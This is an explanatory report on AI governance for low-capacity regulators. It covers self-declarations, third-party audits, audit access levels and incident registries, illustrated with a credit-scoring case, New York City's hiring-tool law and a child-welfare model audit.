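# Third-party AI audits and shared incident registries for regulators with little capacity

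## What a regulator with little capacity can and cannot do

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) place most of their duties on developers, which build a model or system, and deployers, which put it to use. Depending on the country, these companies may have to test a system for bias, keep records of how it works, or report accidents. A public authority then has to find out whether they did, which takes people who understand the technology, money to pay them, and powers that companies take seriously. Many of the states now adopting AI rules are short of these, but they can still draw on outside help. In a third-party audit, a body independent of the developer and the deployer examines a system or a company against stated criteria. An incident registry is a structured record of cases in which AI systems caused harm, and several countries can share one.

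An ordinary case illustrates most of the difficulties. A lender (the deployer) decides on loan applications with a credit-scoring system bought from a supplier in another country (the developer). If the system turns down applicants from one region more often than their finances would justify, those applicants are unlikely to notice, because each sees only their own refusal. To find and fix the fault, somebody has to obtain the lender's records, compare how the system treats different groups, and make the lender or the supplier change something.

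### What capacity consists of

A weak-capacity regulator is a public authority with legal duties over AI but too few staff, too little money or too little leverage to check companies itself. The EU's 2024 AI Act has served as a model for bills as far away as Chile. Its *Article 70*, as published by the European Commission, requires member states to give their national authorities "adequate technical, financial and human resources", including enough permanently available personnel. A regulator also needs legal powers and, in the many states that host no large AI developer, leverage over companies based abroad.

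Bangladesh shows the staffing problem. Its national AI policy, published in early 2026, provides for seven regulatory bodies and an oversight committee with quasi-judicial powers, and would make impact assessments compulsory for high-risk systems. In *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, Chowdhury and Das (2026), both former Bangladeshi civil servants, predict that the new bodies will at first be staffed by officials on temporary assignment from other ministries. One of the seven, the National Data Governance Authority, would probably start with a dozen officials from the government's information technology division, most of them without a background in machine learning. If their forecast is right, the officials who learn the work may return to their ministries a few years later.

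Rwanda's government approved a national AI policy in April 2023 and estimated that carrying it out would cost US$76.5 million over five years. According to Chowdhury and Das, it had raised US$1.2 million, or about 1.6 percent, as of 2023. That figure is from the policy's first year and doesn't include anything Rwanda raised later, and the US$76.5 million covers the whole policy, not oversight alone. The Responsible AI Office that the policy called for had not opened by April 2026. Ghana also promised a Responsible AI Office in its 2023 strategy, and Indonesia promised an AI Ethics Council in its 2020 strategy, but neither body exists. Lack of money can also affect who shapes the rules. In Nigeria, Google committed US$2.1 million to the development of the 2025 AI strategy, and a Google report recommending a cloud-first approach to computing guided the strategy's content.

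Technical skill is only partly a matter of money. For *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, Dias interviewed 20 practitioners who assess AI systems in Asia, Latin America and Africa. Many named lack of computing power as a major obstacle. Only 33 countries host data centres able to train or run AI models, and paid access to a closed model for testing can cost thousands of dollars. Methods from abroad may also miss local problems. A standard English-language test for bias in question-answering systems covers race, gender, religion and several other traits but leaves out caste. Evaluators in India therefore had to rework its questions, translate them into seven languages, check the translations and devise new measures before they could begin.

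The lender's system is easier to check than a large language model because the work depends more on loan records and a good statistician than on a data centre. The statistician matters because the lender's files show repayments only for people who received a loan. Applicants whom the system wrongly refused have no repayment history in those files, so an official who does not know to look for this gap could compare the figures and find nothing wrong.

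*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform many different tasks, in nineteen countries and the EU. None of these jurisdictions is home to a frontier AI developer. The paper identifies 144 bodies with a role in overseeing general-purpose AI, of which 48 percent have enforcement powers, 14 percent have constrained powers and 37 percent have none. The remaining two bodies are national legislatures. Most of the 144 are ministries, sector regulators and other institutions that existed before they were given a role in AI oversight.

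Enforcement powers are much rarer among the 31 of the 144 bodies that governments created specifically for AI. Only four have them: the EU's AI Office, two authorities in the United Arab Emirates, and Kenya's Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner, which so far exists only in a bill. Enforcement powers and AI mandates therefore tend to belong to different bodies. Even the 48 percent figure probably overstates how many bodies can enforce rules in practice, since Schwab and colleagues recorded the powers each body has on paper, not whether it has the staff or budget to use them. However, they counted only bodies that the rules name, so they missed any authority that is active without being mentioned there.

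Leverage is the part that a state can do least about on its own. The regulator can reach the lender, which has an office, customers and probably a licence in the country, but the supplier may have none of these. According to Schwab and colleagues, each of their twenty jurisdictions has to govern models built elsewhere "by companies it cannot license or tax". If the supplier refuses to share the data it trained the system on, the regulator may have little left to threaten except keeping the product out of a market that the supplier can do without. Other levers, such as conditions on public purchasing and pressure through the domestic lender, take some work to set up.

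### Weak regulators in rich countries

Wealthier states have these problems too. The AI Act gave the EU's 27 members until 2 August 2025 to name a market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems in use and on sale, and a notifying authority, which approves and monitors the outside bodies that assess them. The study *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that most states were behind schedule a week before the deadline. By 17 June 2026, more than ten months after the deadline, nine states had designated both authorities, twelve had done so only in part, and six had designated neither, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the law.

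The exact number that were on time is unclear, but at most six of the 27 can have met the deadline in full, because three of the nine, Italy, Slovenia and Finland, acted through laws that took effect between October 2025 and January 2026. Some sources give a figure of eight, including Chowdhury and Das, who use it for states that had formally designated enforcement bodies. That figure appears to come from the Commission's list of national contact points, on which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight names in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The list is a poor measure of who was on time. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marks three of the eight as awaiting a final national decision and leaves the entry blank for Denmark, whose law came into force on the day of the deadline.

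Germany, the EU's largest economy, was among the states that missed the date, as Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews. Its cabinet adopted a draft law in February 2026, and in June the draft still had to pass both chambers of parliament. A late law does not prove a lack of money or skill, since ministries may disagree about who should get the job. The effect on the lender's customers is much the same either way, because nobody in a state can use the Act's powers until the state names an authority. Those powers include access to a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, and the right to impose penalties. But source code is of little use to an office where no one can read it, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, lists capacity constraints among the reasons member states were struggling with enforcement.

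At EU level, the Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to demand access to the most advanced models. Its evaluation unit then had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By October the Commission was facing criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Thirty-six specialists would be a large team for a regulator in Kigali or Dhaka, but the Commission's unit has to examine the products of some of the best-funded companies in the world.

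A capable state can also have weak agencies. Ireland gave market surveillance under the Act to 15 existing bodies, and Finland appointed its energy and medicines authorities, among others. This gives the work to people who know their sector, but each body must find or borrow AI expertise, and a small one may be about as poorly equipped for the work as the Bangladeshi authority with its dozen officials.

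### What readiness indices measure

The Global Index on Responsible AI scores countries on how well prepared they are to govern AI. The Global Center on AI Governance, a South African think tank, compiled it with a local expert in each of 135 countries. The average score is about 35 out of 100, according to African Wireless Communications' *AI is advancing faster than governments can protect people* (2026). Countries of the Global North average 55, those of the Global South 27, and African countries 22. The experts found evidence of implementation for 55 percent of the frameworks in force, and for 45 percent of those in the Global South. In the AGILE Index 2025, which covers 40 countries, middle-income countries trail high-income ones by over 40 percentage points in the ability to implement regulation, as Chowdhury and Das report.

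Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

These scores show roughly where help is needed, but they are a poor guide to what a particular regulator can do. On the Global Index, Nigeria (45.93) scores slightly higher than Singapore (45.21). Yet for general-purpose AI, Schwab and colleagues found thirteen instruments in Singapore, including published methods for testing AI systems, and only an unpassed bill in Nigeria. The index gives points for policies linked to human rights, civil society engagement and enabling conditions, and a country can score respectably on all of these without employing anyone who could test the lender's system.

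### The basic terms, in the lender's case

Suppose the law forbids credit-scoring systems from discriminating. The cheapest way for a supplier to show that it complies is *self-attestation*, which means signing a statement that its system meets the rule, with no outside check. In the rules that Schwab and colleagues mapped, the most common arrangement is for companies to check themselves.

The lender may hire a consultant to test the system before buying it, rather than rely on the supplier's word. This is a *second-party audit*, meaning one commissioned by a party with a stake in the system, such as its buyer or funder. The lender has good reason to look hard for errors that would lose it money, but less reason to look for discrimination that would not. In a *third-party audit*, the examiner is independent of both companies. Dias classifies audits slightly differently, separating checks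 inside the company from those by professionals under contract to it and those by independent organisations such as universities or civil society groups. Under this scheme, an audit firm paid by the supplier is external, but its independence depends on the terms of the contract.

If the examination goes well, the outside body may issue a *certification*, a statement that the company or the system meets a standard. A certificate that covers only the supplier's management procedures does not establish that this scoring model treats applicants fairly. *Accreditation* is formal recognition that an auditor or certification body is competent and independent. It is attractive when a regulator has few staff, because the regulator can vet a handful of auditors instead of hundreds of systems, but many countries have no auditors to vet.

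An *independent review board* is a standing panel outside the company that approves risky uses, investigates serious incidents, or does both. It might decide whether the lender may let the system refuse loans without a human looking at the application.

A *serious incident* is an event in which an AI system causes harm above a threshold set in law. The definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious violations of human rights or breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property, communities or the environment. Unlawful discrimination against loan applicants from a whole region could well qualify. Qiao and colleagues define an AI incident more broadly, with no minimum severity for infringements of rights or loss of property, so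 one wrongly refused loan might count. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, the lender's staff might notice during a trial that an update would reject nearly everyone from one district because of a data error, and stop it before any applicant is harmed. Other lenders, possibly in other countries, may be about to install the same update, and a shared *incident registry* is meant to warn them.

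### Where outside help stops

Auditors look for faults before they cause harm, or at least before they cause more. A registry records failures and near misses after they happen, and can reveal faults that no auditor thought to test for. Neither enforces anything unless its findings lead to consequences. The UK's AI Security Institute has the technical skill that most regulators lack, but it has no statutory mandate, tests the models that companies choose to submit, and cannot compel a developer to change one. In the lender's case, an accurate audit report does not help the applicants unless someone can fine the lender, order it to stop using the system, or withhold something it needs.

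A regulator with a few competent people can require the lender to hand over its records and commission an audit, and it can receive incident reports. It can also practise *reliance*, which means using another authority's assessment in place of its own while keeping the final decision. It cannot test every system on the market, and without help it is unlikely to be able to inspect a foreign supplier that refuses to cooperate. Chowdhury and Das recommend that developing countries begin with one well-funded body with real authority, covering two or three sectors, instead of seven bodies covering the whole economy. Their advice also applies to a regulator that outsources most of its checking, because it still needs its own staff to choose the auditors, recognise worthless reports and decide what happens to the lender.

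## Judging whether a company's own declaration can be trusted

The regulator gets an answer at almost no cost when the supplier of the credit-scoring system signs a statement that its product does not discriminate. Schwab and colleagues counted 136 provisions on evaluating general-purpose AI, only six of them in binding law. Of the 136, 90 provide for self-assessment and 30 allow evaluation by an independent party, with some offering a choice and so appearing in both counts.

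Most of these provisions also name a type of test without setting a pass mark. A supplier required to "test for bias" could run one test, get a bad result and truthfully declare that it had tested. That declaration would be useless to the regulator even if every company were honest, so the rule first has to be specific enough that a company could fail to meet it.

### When a false declaration pays

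Suppose the rule is specific and a company has not followed it. The company can spend the money to comply, or it can sign a false declaration and hope that nobody checks. Signing pays when

C > p × F

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that the regulator catches and punishes the company, and F is the penalty. To make honesty the cheaper choice, the penalty has to exceed C ÷ p.

The numbers in this example are assumptions. A regulator oversees 200 companies and inspects five chosen at random each year, so each company has a 2.5 percent chance of being inspected that year. Complying costs US$200,000 a year. If an inspection always uncovers a false declaration, the fine must exceed US$8 million (US$200,000 ÷ 0.025) for lying to cost more than complying on average. With a fine of US$1 million, the expected penalty is only US$25,000 a year, an eighth of what the company saves by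 lying.

In practice p is lower than the inspection rate, because the inspector has to recognise the fault and the fine has to be upheld if the company appeals. If inspectors miss half of the false declarations, the necessary fine doubles to US$16 million. A lower fine is enough if the US$200,000 is a single expense that covers five years and the company risks an inspection in each of them. The chance of at least one inspection is then 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 11.9 percent, and the necessary fine falls to about US$1.7 million. One-off duties are therefore easier to enforce through declarations than duties that cost the same amount every year.

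A legislature could set a fine of US$8 million, but a regulator with little capacity may not be able to collect it. A foreign supplier that expects to earn US$1 million in the country can leave rather than pay more than that, so the real penalty is about US$1 million. Deterring a false declaration would then take a chance of punishment above 20 percent, which means more than 40 inspections a year instead of five.

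The condition applies to a company that considers only money. Some managers will refuse to sign a false statement, and others may fear bad publicity or overestimate the chance of an inspection. So the calculation shows where cheating is profitable but is little help in predicting how many companies will cheat.

### Who can see the fault

Rare inspections would matter less if buyers punished dishonest suppliers. Suppose two suppliers offer the lender similar systems, and only one has spent the US$200,000 on testing. The lender might pay extra for the tested system, but it can't tell which one that is because both suppliers have signed the same statement. The honest supplier can't recover the cost of testing through a higher price, so it has to accept a lower profit or test less. Economists call this adverse selection. Unchecked declarations can therefore make honest companies worse over time,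 as well as shelter dishonest ones.

A developer usually knows far more about its system's faults than anyone else. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a company's tests, whether the results hold in other settings, or whether the company softened or withheld bad ones. They argue that publishing everything would not solve this, because some details are legitimately confidential and others take an expert to interpret. They want outside auditors to have secure access to companies' internal information. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and so have an interest in that remedy, though their description of the problem doesn't depend on it.

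Victims could report faults, but rejected loan applicants may not know that software was involved. Other outsiders do find faults. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 failures from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases. Companies' internal monitoring detected 24 of them, or 5 percent. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators and legal proceedings revealed the other 456.

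Companies probably catch a larger share of their faults than this, since faults they find and quietly fix seldom reach a public database. The paper also reports that 87.5 percent of the internally detected cases complied at least partly with the EU's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3 percent of the others. This is weak evidence for internal monitoring, because the paper used how an incident came to light as one sign of whether the company had been monitoring.

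### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City tried to avoid relying on companies' word with *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which requires a yearly "bias audit" of automated tools that employers use to screen applicants or candidates for promotion. The law defines this audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". It took effect in July 2023, after two delays, and was the first law anywhere to require such audits of commercial hiring systems.

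Employers have to post a summary of the latest audit on their website. They must also tell candidates that they use such a tool, which qualifications and characteristics it assesses, and how to request an alternative. They don't have to grant the request unless another law requires them to.

The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. For tools that score candidates instead of selecting them, auditors compare the shares of each group that score above the median. US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths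 rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The law's scope also depends on self-attestation, because each employer decides whether its own use of a tool is covered. Outsiders have no formal way to challenge that decision. Under the city's rules, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human decisions. Two employers with identical software can reach opposite answers, and one that decides it is exempt doesn't have to sign anything or tell anyone.

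In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job seeker would, about five months after the law took effect. Among 391 employers, they found 18 (about 5 percent) with posted audit reports and 13 (about 3 percent) with posted notices.

These low rates do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used such tools. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid them, even without enforcement. Others may have judged themselves exempt, sent their notices by email, or commissioned an audit and decided not to publish it. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an observer can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking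 the law.

The audits that employers published looked good. In those that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 percent of the 386 impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, or employers with worse results may have withheld them. They had a reason to, since a bad audit could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency bring a discrimination case. The cost of complying, C, therefore includes the lawsuits that publishing honestly may lead to, which can be far more expensive than the audit.

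The city's fines are modest by comparison, at US$500 to US$1,500 per violation per day. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at US$547,500 a year, but the ceiling is uncertain because the law doesn't specify whether a violation means one system, one applicant or one job posting. If complying cost the US$200,000 assumed earlier, a fine of US$547,500 would deter a calculating employer only if the chance of being fined exceeded 36.5 percent.

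Most employers lease their hiring tools, and typically neither they nor their auditors can see the vendor's training data or how the system works internally. An employer can therefore make a false declaration in good faith, as can a lender that repeats its supplier's assurances.

Over a longer period, up to early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. The search took hundreds of hours because the city had no public repository, and some employers or auditors had posted new audits at the same web address as the old ones, erasing the earlier results. Many audits also lacked data on applicants' race or sex, and Gerchick and colleagues show that the true ratio could often be below 0.8 even when the reported ratio was not. In the example of the 100 men and 100 women, suppose the tool also rejected 20 applicants who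 did not state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool selected 40 of 120 women, and the ratio falls from 0.8 to about 0.67.

### What the comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, reviewed New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases in the same audits.

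No court has tested these potential breaches. But if an inspector noticed only one in 17 false declarations, the chance of punishment in the worked example would fall from 2.5 percent to about 0.15 percent, and the necessary fine would rise from US$8 million to US$136 million.

The department relied mainly on complaints to learn about violations, but it received few. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT company, reports two in two years. Job seekers seldom know that a tool has assessed them or whether the law covers it, and those who did complain could easily fail to reach the department. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75 percent of their calls about hiring tools never got there.

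The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection licenses more than 45,000 businesses in over 45 industries, so it is not a tiny office. According to DLA Piper, the comptroller blamed the department's poor reviews on a failure to follow procedure. Staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The comptroller's staff found the 17 problems in the same published audits, so better reading would have caught them without access to the software. This is encouraging for a regulator with little capacity, which can afford a checklist and a few days of a statistician's time more easily than a testing laboratory.

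The department accepted most of the recommendations and promised to interview companies and ask for demonstrations of their tools where appropriate. It has also gained a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert from the law firm WilmerHale. The alert advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. If employers follow this advice, their estimate of p has probably risen, but it is too early to tell whether more of them will publish audits.

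New York City's government also relies on its own agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

### Voluntary reports under the Hiroshima Process

Local Law 144 at least carries a fine, whereas the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process is voluntary. The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies launched the framework in February 2025. Companies that develop or deploy advanced AI answer 39 questions about how they identify and manage risks, and the OECD publishes the answers. By late November 2025 it had received 24 reports, nine from Japan and seven from the United States.

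*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviews all 24 reports and draws on a survey of people who work on AI and interviews with some of those involved. Most answers were too general to verify. Companies did not clearly separate procedures already in use from those they were planning or trying out. They wrote about red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or benchmark results. This is partly because many of the questions ask whether a company does something, not how. Some leading developers could have answered in detail but mostly linked to their own policy documents. A company can change these pages later, so a regulator that relies on them should save a copy.

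Only one of the 24 reports concentrated on specific models. The rest described the company as a whole or mixed the two approaches, which makes it hard to learn about a particular product or compare companies. Bogen and colleagues observe that reporting better practices may do little for a company's reputation if readers cannot see the difference, and that companies with worse practices may resist changes that would make comparison easier. This is the same problem as with the two suppliers, except that here the companies choose whether to make a declaration.

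Preparing a report can still lead a company to settle who is responsible for what and to notice gaps in its policies, and business customers can learn something about a supplier before they sign a contract. Bogen and colleagues recommend that companies state which parts of a report an outsider has audited, who the auditor was and what they found. A regulator can already use a report as a list of claims to check. If the credit-scoring supplier has publicly stated that it tests its products for bias, the regulator can ask for the results of the last test.

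### The case for accepting declarations

Declarations cost much less than audits. One official can collect 200 declarations, while 200 audits at an assumed US$50,000 each would cost US$10 million, more than eight times what Rwanda had raised for its entire AI policy in 2023. A supplier can also sign a new declaration on the day it updates its system, whereas an audit may take months to arrange. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks if the system changes. Outside auditors are also not always more truthful than the companies they examine. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution as lower than it was.

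A company's declaration is enough for claims that officials can easily check. If a company declares that its chatbot tells users they are talking to a machine, any official can open the chatbot and look. A false declaration is likely to be discovered, so a small fine will deter it. Under New York's law, anyone can check whether an employer has posted an audit, but checking whether the employer was right to consider itself exempt requires access to its hiring process.

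Strong liability can also replace inspections, because the people harmed do the checking. If a delivery robot hits a parked car, the owner will notice and can sue. A written declaration may help, since it records what the company promised and who signed. But this works only if victims notice the harm and can trace it to the system, the courts function, and the company has assets the courts can reach. The rejected loan applicants don't meet the first condition, and the foreign supplier may not meet the last.

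### A test for accepting a declaration

A regulator can put four questions to any declaration it receives:

1. Could it be false? It should name the version of the system, the test, the result and the date.
2. Could someone outside the company discover that it was false, at a cost the regulator or the victims can afford?
3. Would a company that lied expect to lose more than it saved? The estimate should use the real chance of punishment, including the chance that an inspector misses the fault, and count any damages that victims are likely to win.
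4. If the declaration turned out to be false, could the regulator stop the harm and put it right?

The regulator can accept the declaration if all four answers are yes. If the first answer is no, it should send the declaration back to be rewritten. If any other answer is no, it needs the underlying records or an outside examination, at least for systems that can do serious harm. The regulator should ask the same questions about claims of exemption. If New York had required employers to file a signed statement explaining why their tools fell outside the law, Wright and colleagues could have counted the exemptions, and the department could have checked a sample of them.

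The lender's declaration that it keeps every loan application file for five years passes easily, because an official can ask for ten old files chosen at random. The supplier's declaration that its system "does not discriminate" fails the first question. The supplier could rewrite it to state that the current version approves applicants from the northern region at 0.95 times the rate of applicants elsewhere with similar finances. That statement could be false, but the applicants have no way to find out, and the supplier may have little to lose in the country. The regulator can reach the lender, so it should get the loan records there and have a statistician calculate the ratio.

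## Deciding what to audit on a limited budget

A regulator that can pay for only half a dozen thorough audits a year has to choose which systems to audit. For each one, it then has to decide what the auditor will examine, what result counts as a failure and which records the auditor needs. It should make these decisions before hiring anyone, because an auditor without instructions will tend to test whatever is easiest to obtain.

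### Listing and ranking the systems

Most governments do not know which systems are in use. Researchers have documented 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, but *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) reports that there is little or no public information on whether these are still running, who operates them or how well they work. The paper comes from Eticas, an organisation that audits AI systems. Its search of ten years of records from Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia found fewer than twenty published external examinations of AI systems in use.

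A regulator can start with two or three sectors and send each deployer a one-page form. The form should ask for the supplier and version of each system, the decision it informs, the number of people it affects each year and whether staff can overrule it. Dias recommends a broader national risk assessment that draws on affected communities and local experts as well as engineers. That would reveal harms the deployers have not noticed, but it takes longer, so a small office might hold a few workshops while the forms come in.

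Suppose the list contains a government chatbot, the lender's credit-scoring system and a hospital alarm that warns nurses when a patient is getting worse. All the figures are assumed. The chatbot answers 2 million people a year and misleads 100,000 of them. The lender handles 100,000 applications and wrongly refuses 2,000. The alarm covers 20,000 patients, and a fault in it leads to 20 deaths.

It is better to sort systems by the severity and reversibility of the harm, and use the number of people affected to order those that are about equally dangerous. Ranking by number alone would put the chatbot first and the hospital last, even though most people whom the chatbot misleads can ask again and a refused applicant may still get a loan next year, while nothing can be done for the patients.

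The regulator should move a system up the ranking if its victims are unlikely to notice the harm, as with the loan applicants, because nobody else will report it, and down if the regulator could not act on the result. It should also choose a few systems at random, since the ranking depends on what deployers wrote on the form.

### Model, system or company

An auditor can examine a model on its own, the whole system in which a deployer uses it, or the way a company manages its AI work. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) argue that the choice should rest on a clear link between the use of the system and the risk.

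For most regulators with little capacity, that is a reason to audit the deployed system. The lender's supplier provides a score, but the lender chooses the cut-off below which it refuses a loan, and a model that looks acceptable in the supplier's tests may treat one region badly at that cut-off. Dias makes a similar point about applications built on general-purpose models from abroad, where testing only the model leaves out the instructions and filters that the deployer added.

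Sometimes the fault is in how people use the system. By law, a facial recognition system in Buenos Aires could be used only to search for people on a list of fugitives. In 2022, court-ordered examinations found that its operators had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list. The system was ultimately ruled unconstitutional, as Galdon Clavell and Magaard recount. A test of how accurately it matched faces would have missed the problem.

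Brundage and colleagues want auditors of the most advanced developers to examine the whole company, because a developer may run many versions of a model at once and an accurate audit of the best-behaved one can still mislead. This is a good argument for company-wide audits of large laboratories. A regulator concerned with one lender can avoid most of the problem by checking that the version tested is the one in use.

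Examining the company is different from accepting its management certificate. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation governs its AI work, covers policies, procedures and documentation. Suppose the supplier's procedure requires a bias review before each release. The review finds that the system approves northern applicants at 0.6 times the rate of similar applicants elsewhere, but a manager signs a form accepting the risk and the release goes ahead. A certifier could still find that everyone had followed the procedure. The certifier does not measure how the system behaves, so the certificate provides no evidence about it.

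Dias suggests that countries unable to test systems directly could prioritise auditing organisational practices. That is reasonable for a foreign developer whose models the regulator cannot reach. But auditing the lender's practices is a poor substitute for examining its loan records, which the regulator can demand.

### What counts as a failure

According to *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026), an auditor weighs evidence against a specific claim, within a stated scope, and uses criteria to decide whether the claim holds. The criteria are often the weakest part. Faveri and colleagues ask whether a system should pass at 50 percent, 80 percent, 81 percent or some other level, and there is no general answer.

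The regulator therefore has to choose a threshold and write it down before anyone sees the results. For the lender, it might decide that the system fails if applicants from any region get loans at less than 0.8 times the rate of applicants elsewhere with similar finances. The regulator also has to choose which errors matter most. A hospital alarm should miss very few patients, even if that means more false alarms, while an audit of a lender may focus on whether people who would repay get their loans.

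The criteria should include a minimum number of cases, below which the result is "inconclusive" rather than a pass or a fail. Regulators can start from existing guidance, such as the Swiss Federal Audit Office's modular guide to auditing government AI, which auditors can adapt to the risks of each system.

### What each level of access can reveal

With *black-box* access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe the outputs. With *white-box* access, the auditor can also examine the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it learned in training). Access to code, training data, documents and the company's own test results is separate, and *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* calls it *outside-the-box* access.

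Two papers use the term "grey-box" access differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it to mean access to the deployer's logs, instructions and other records of use, without the weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes limited access to a model's internal states and the ability to train it further. A contract should list the items the auditor will receive, because a company could promise grey-box access and provide either kind.

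In the lender's case, a black-box auditor could submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's region. This would reveal whether the system uses region directly, but not whether it marks down a type of employment that is common in the north, which could have the same effect on real applicants. An auditor with access to the lender's records could see that effect, and access to the model's internals could help explain it. Even with full access to the model, an auditor could not tell whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

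Black-box testing of large language models has further limits. Safety filters can hide the underlying model's capabilities, query caps can leave too little data, and no sample covers every possible input.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

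| Level | Access and duration | Can detect | Cannot detect | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Black-box access to several versions, some internal information; weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Intentional concealment; gaps between documents and practice | US$300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Grey-box access, internal records, staff interviews; months | Negligence; selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud; problems outside the sample | US$1 million or more |
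| AAL-3 | White-box access, authority to examine anything; several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification, including of hardware | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, only the first assurance level, AAL-1, was considered achievable immediately, and the top two were considered not yet feasible. At AAL-1 the auditor still takes most of the company's statements on trust, so a regulator should not treat "no evidence of dangerous capabilities" in such a report as evidence that the company was honest.

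Galdon Clavell and Magaard think evaluators worry too much about access to models' internals. In their experience, an audit mostly needs data on what happened to the people a system scored. This holds for lending or hospital care, where outcomes exist, but less well for rare disasters, which an audit should help prevent. The approach also depends on someone releasing the data. Amnesty International tried to audit a system that matches people's records for the Indian state of Telangana, but was refused access and had to publish its method and human rights findings instead. A regulator should secure its right to the records before it pays an auditor.

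### A model that looked 94 percent accurate

Between 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a child-welfare model in an unnamed Latin American country. The model scored 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven administrative sources, and each month it generated suggested alerts for the 5 percent with the highest scores. The institutions that commissioned the audit never published it, so outsiders cannot check the figures that Galdon Clavell and Magaard now report.

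The developers' headline figure was an "area under the curve" of 0.94. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen child who had the predicted outcome than to a randomly chosen child who did not. It measures ranking across all possible cut-offs, so a caseworker who reads it as "94 percent accurate" will misjudge how likely an alert is to be correct.

The outcome was rare, at about 3 children in every 1,000, and at the cut-off in use the model detected 73 percent of them. For 100,000 children, the published rates give:

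- cases: 100,000 × 0.003 = 300
- flagged children: 100,000 × 0.05 = 5,000
- cases found: 300 × 0.73 = 219
- cases missed: 300 − 219 = 81
- share of flags that are right: 219 ÷ 5,000 = 4.4 percent

About 4 in 100 flags were right, and the model missed more than a quarter of the cases. It was still far better than chance, since flagging 5,000 children at random would find only 15 cases. The model could help an office decide which files to read first, but a flag was very weak evidence about any particular family.

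The 0.94 does not reflect this because it does not depend on how common the outcome is. If the outcome were ten times as common and the model ranked children equally well, the figure would still be 0.94, but about 32 in 100 flags would be correct at the same cut-off.

The auditors also found that the model predicted whether a child would enter a protection programme that involved separation from the family, although the ministry described the score as the child's risk of having their rights violated. The developers had tried five possible targets and kept the one they could predict best. Many children suffer serious abuse or neglect without entering such a programme, so the model favoured children who resembled the agency's past cases.

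The developers trained and tested the model without children aged 16 and 17 or children who had no information about their parents, yet it scored both groups every month. Citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction, probably in part because many migrant children had no national identification number and so barely appeared in the data.

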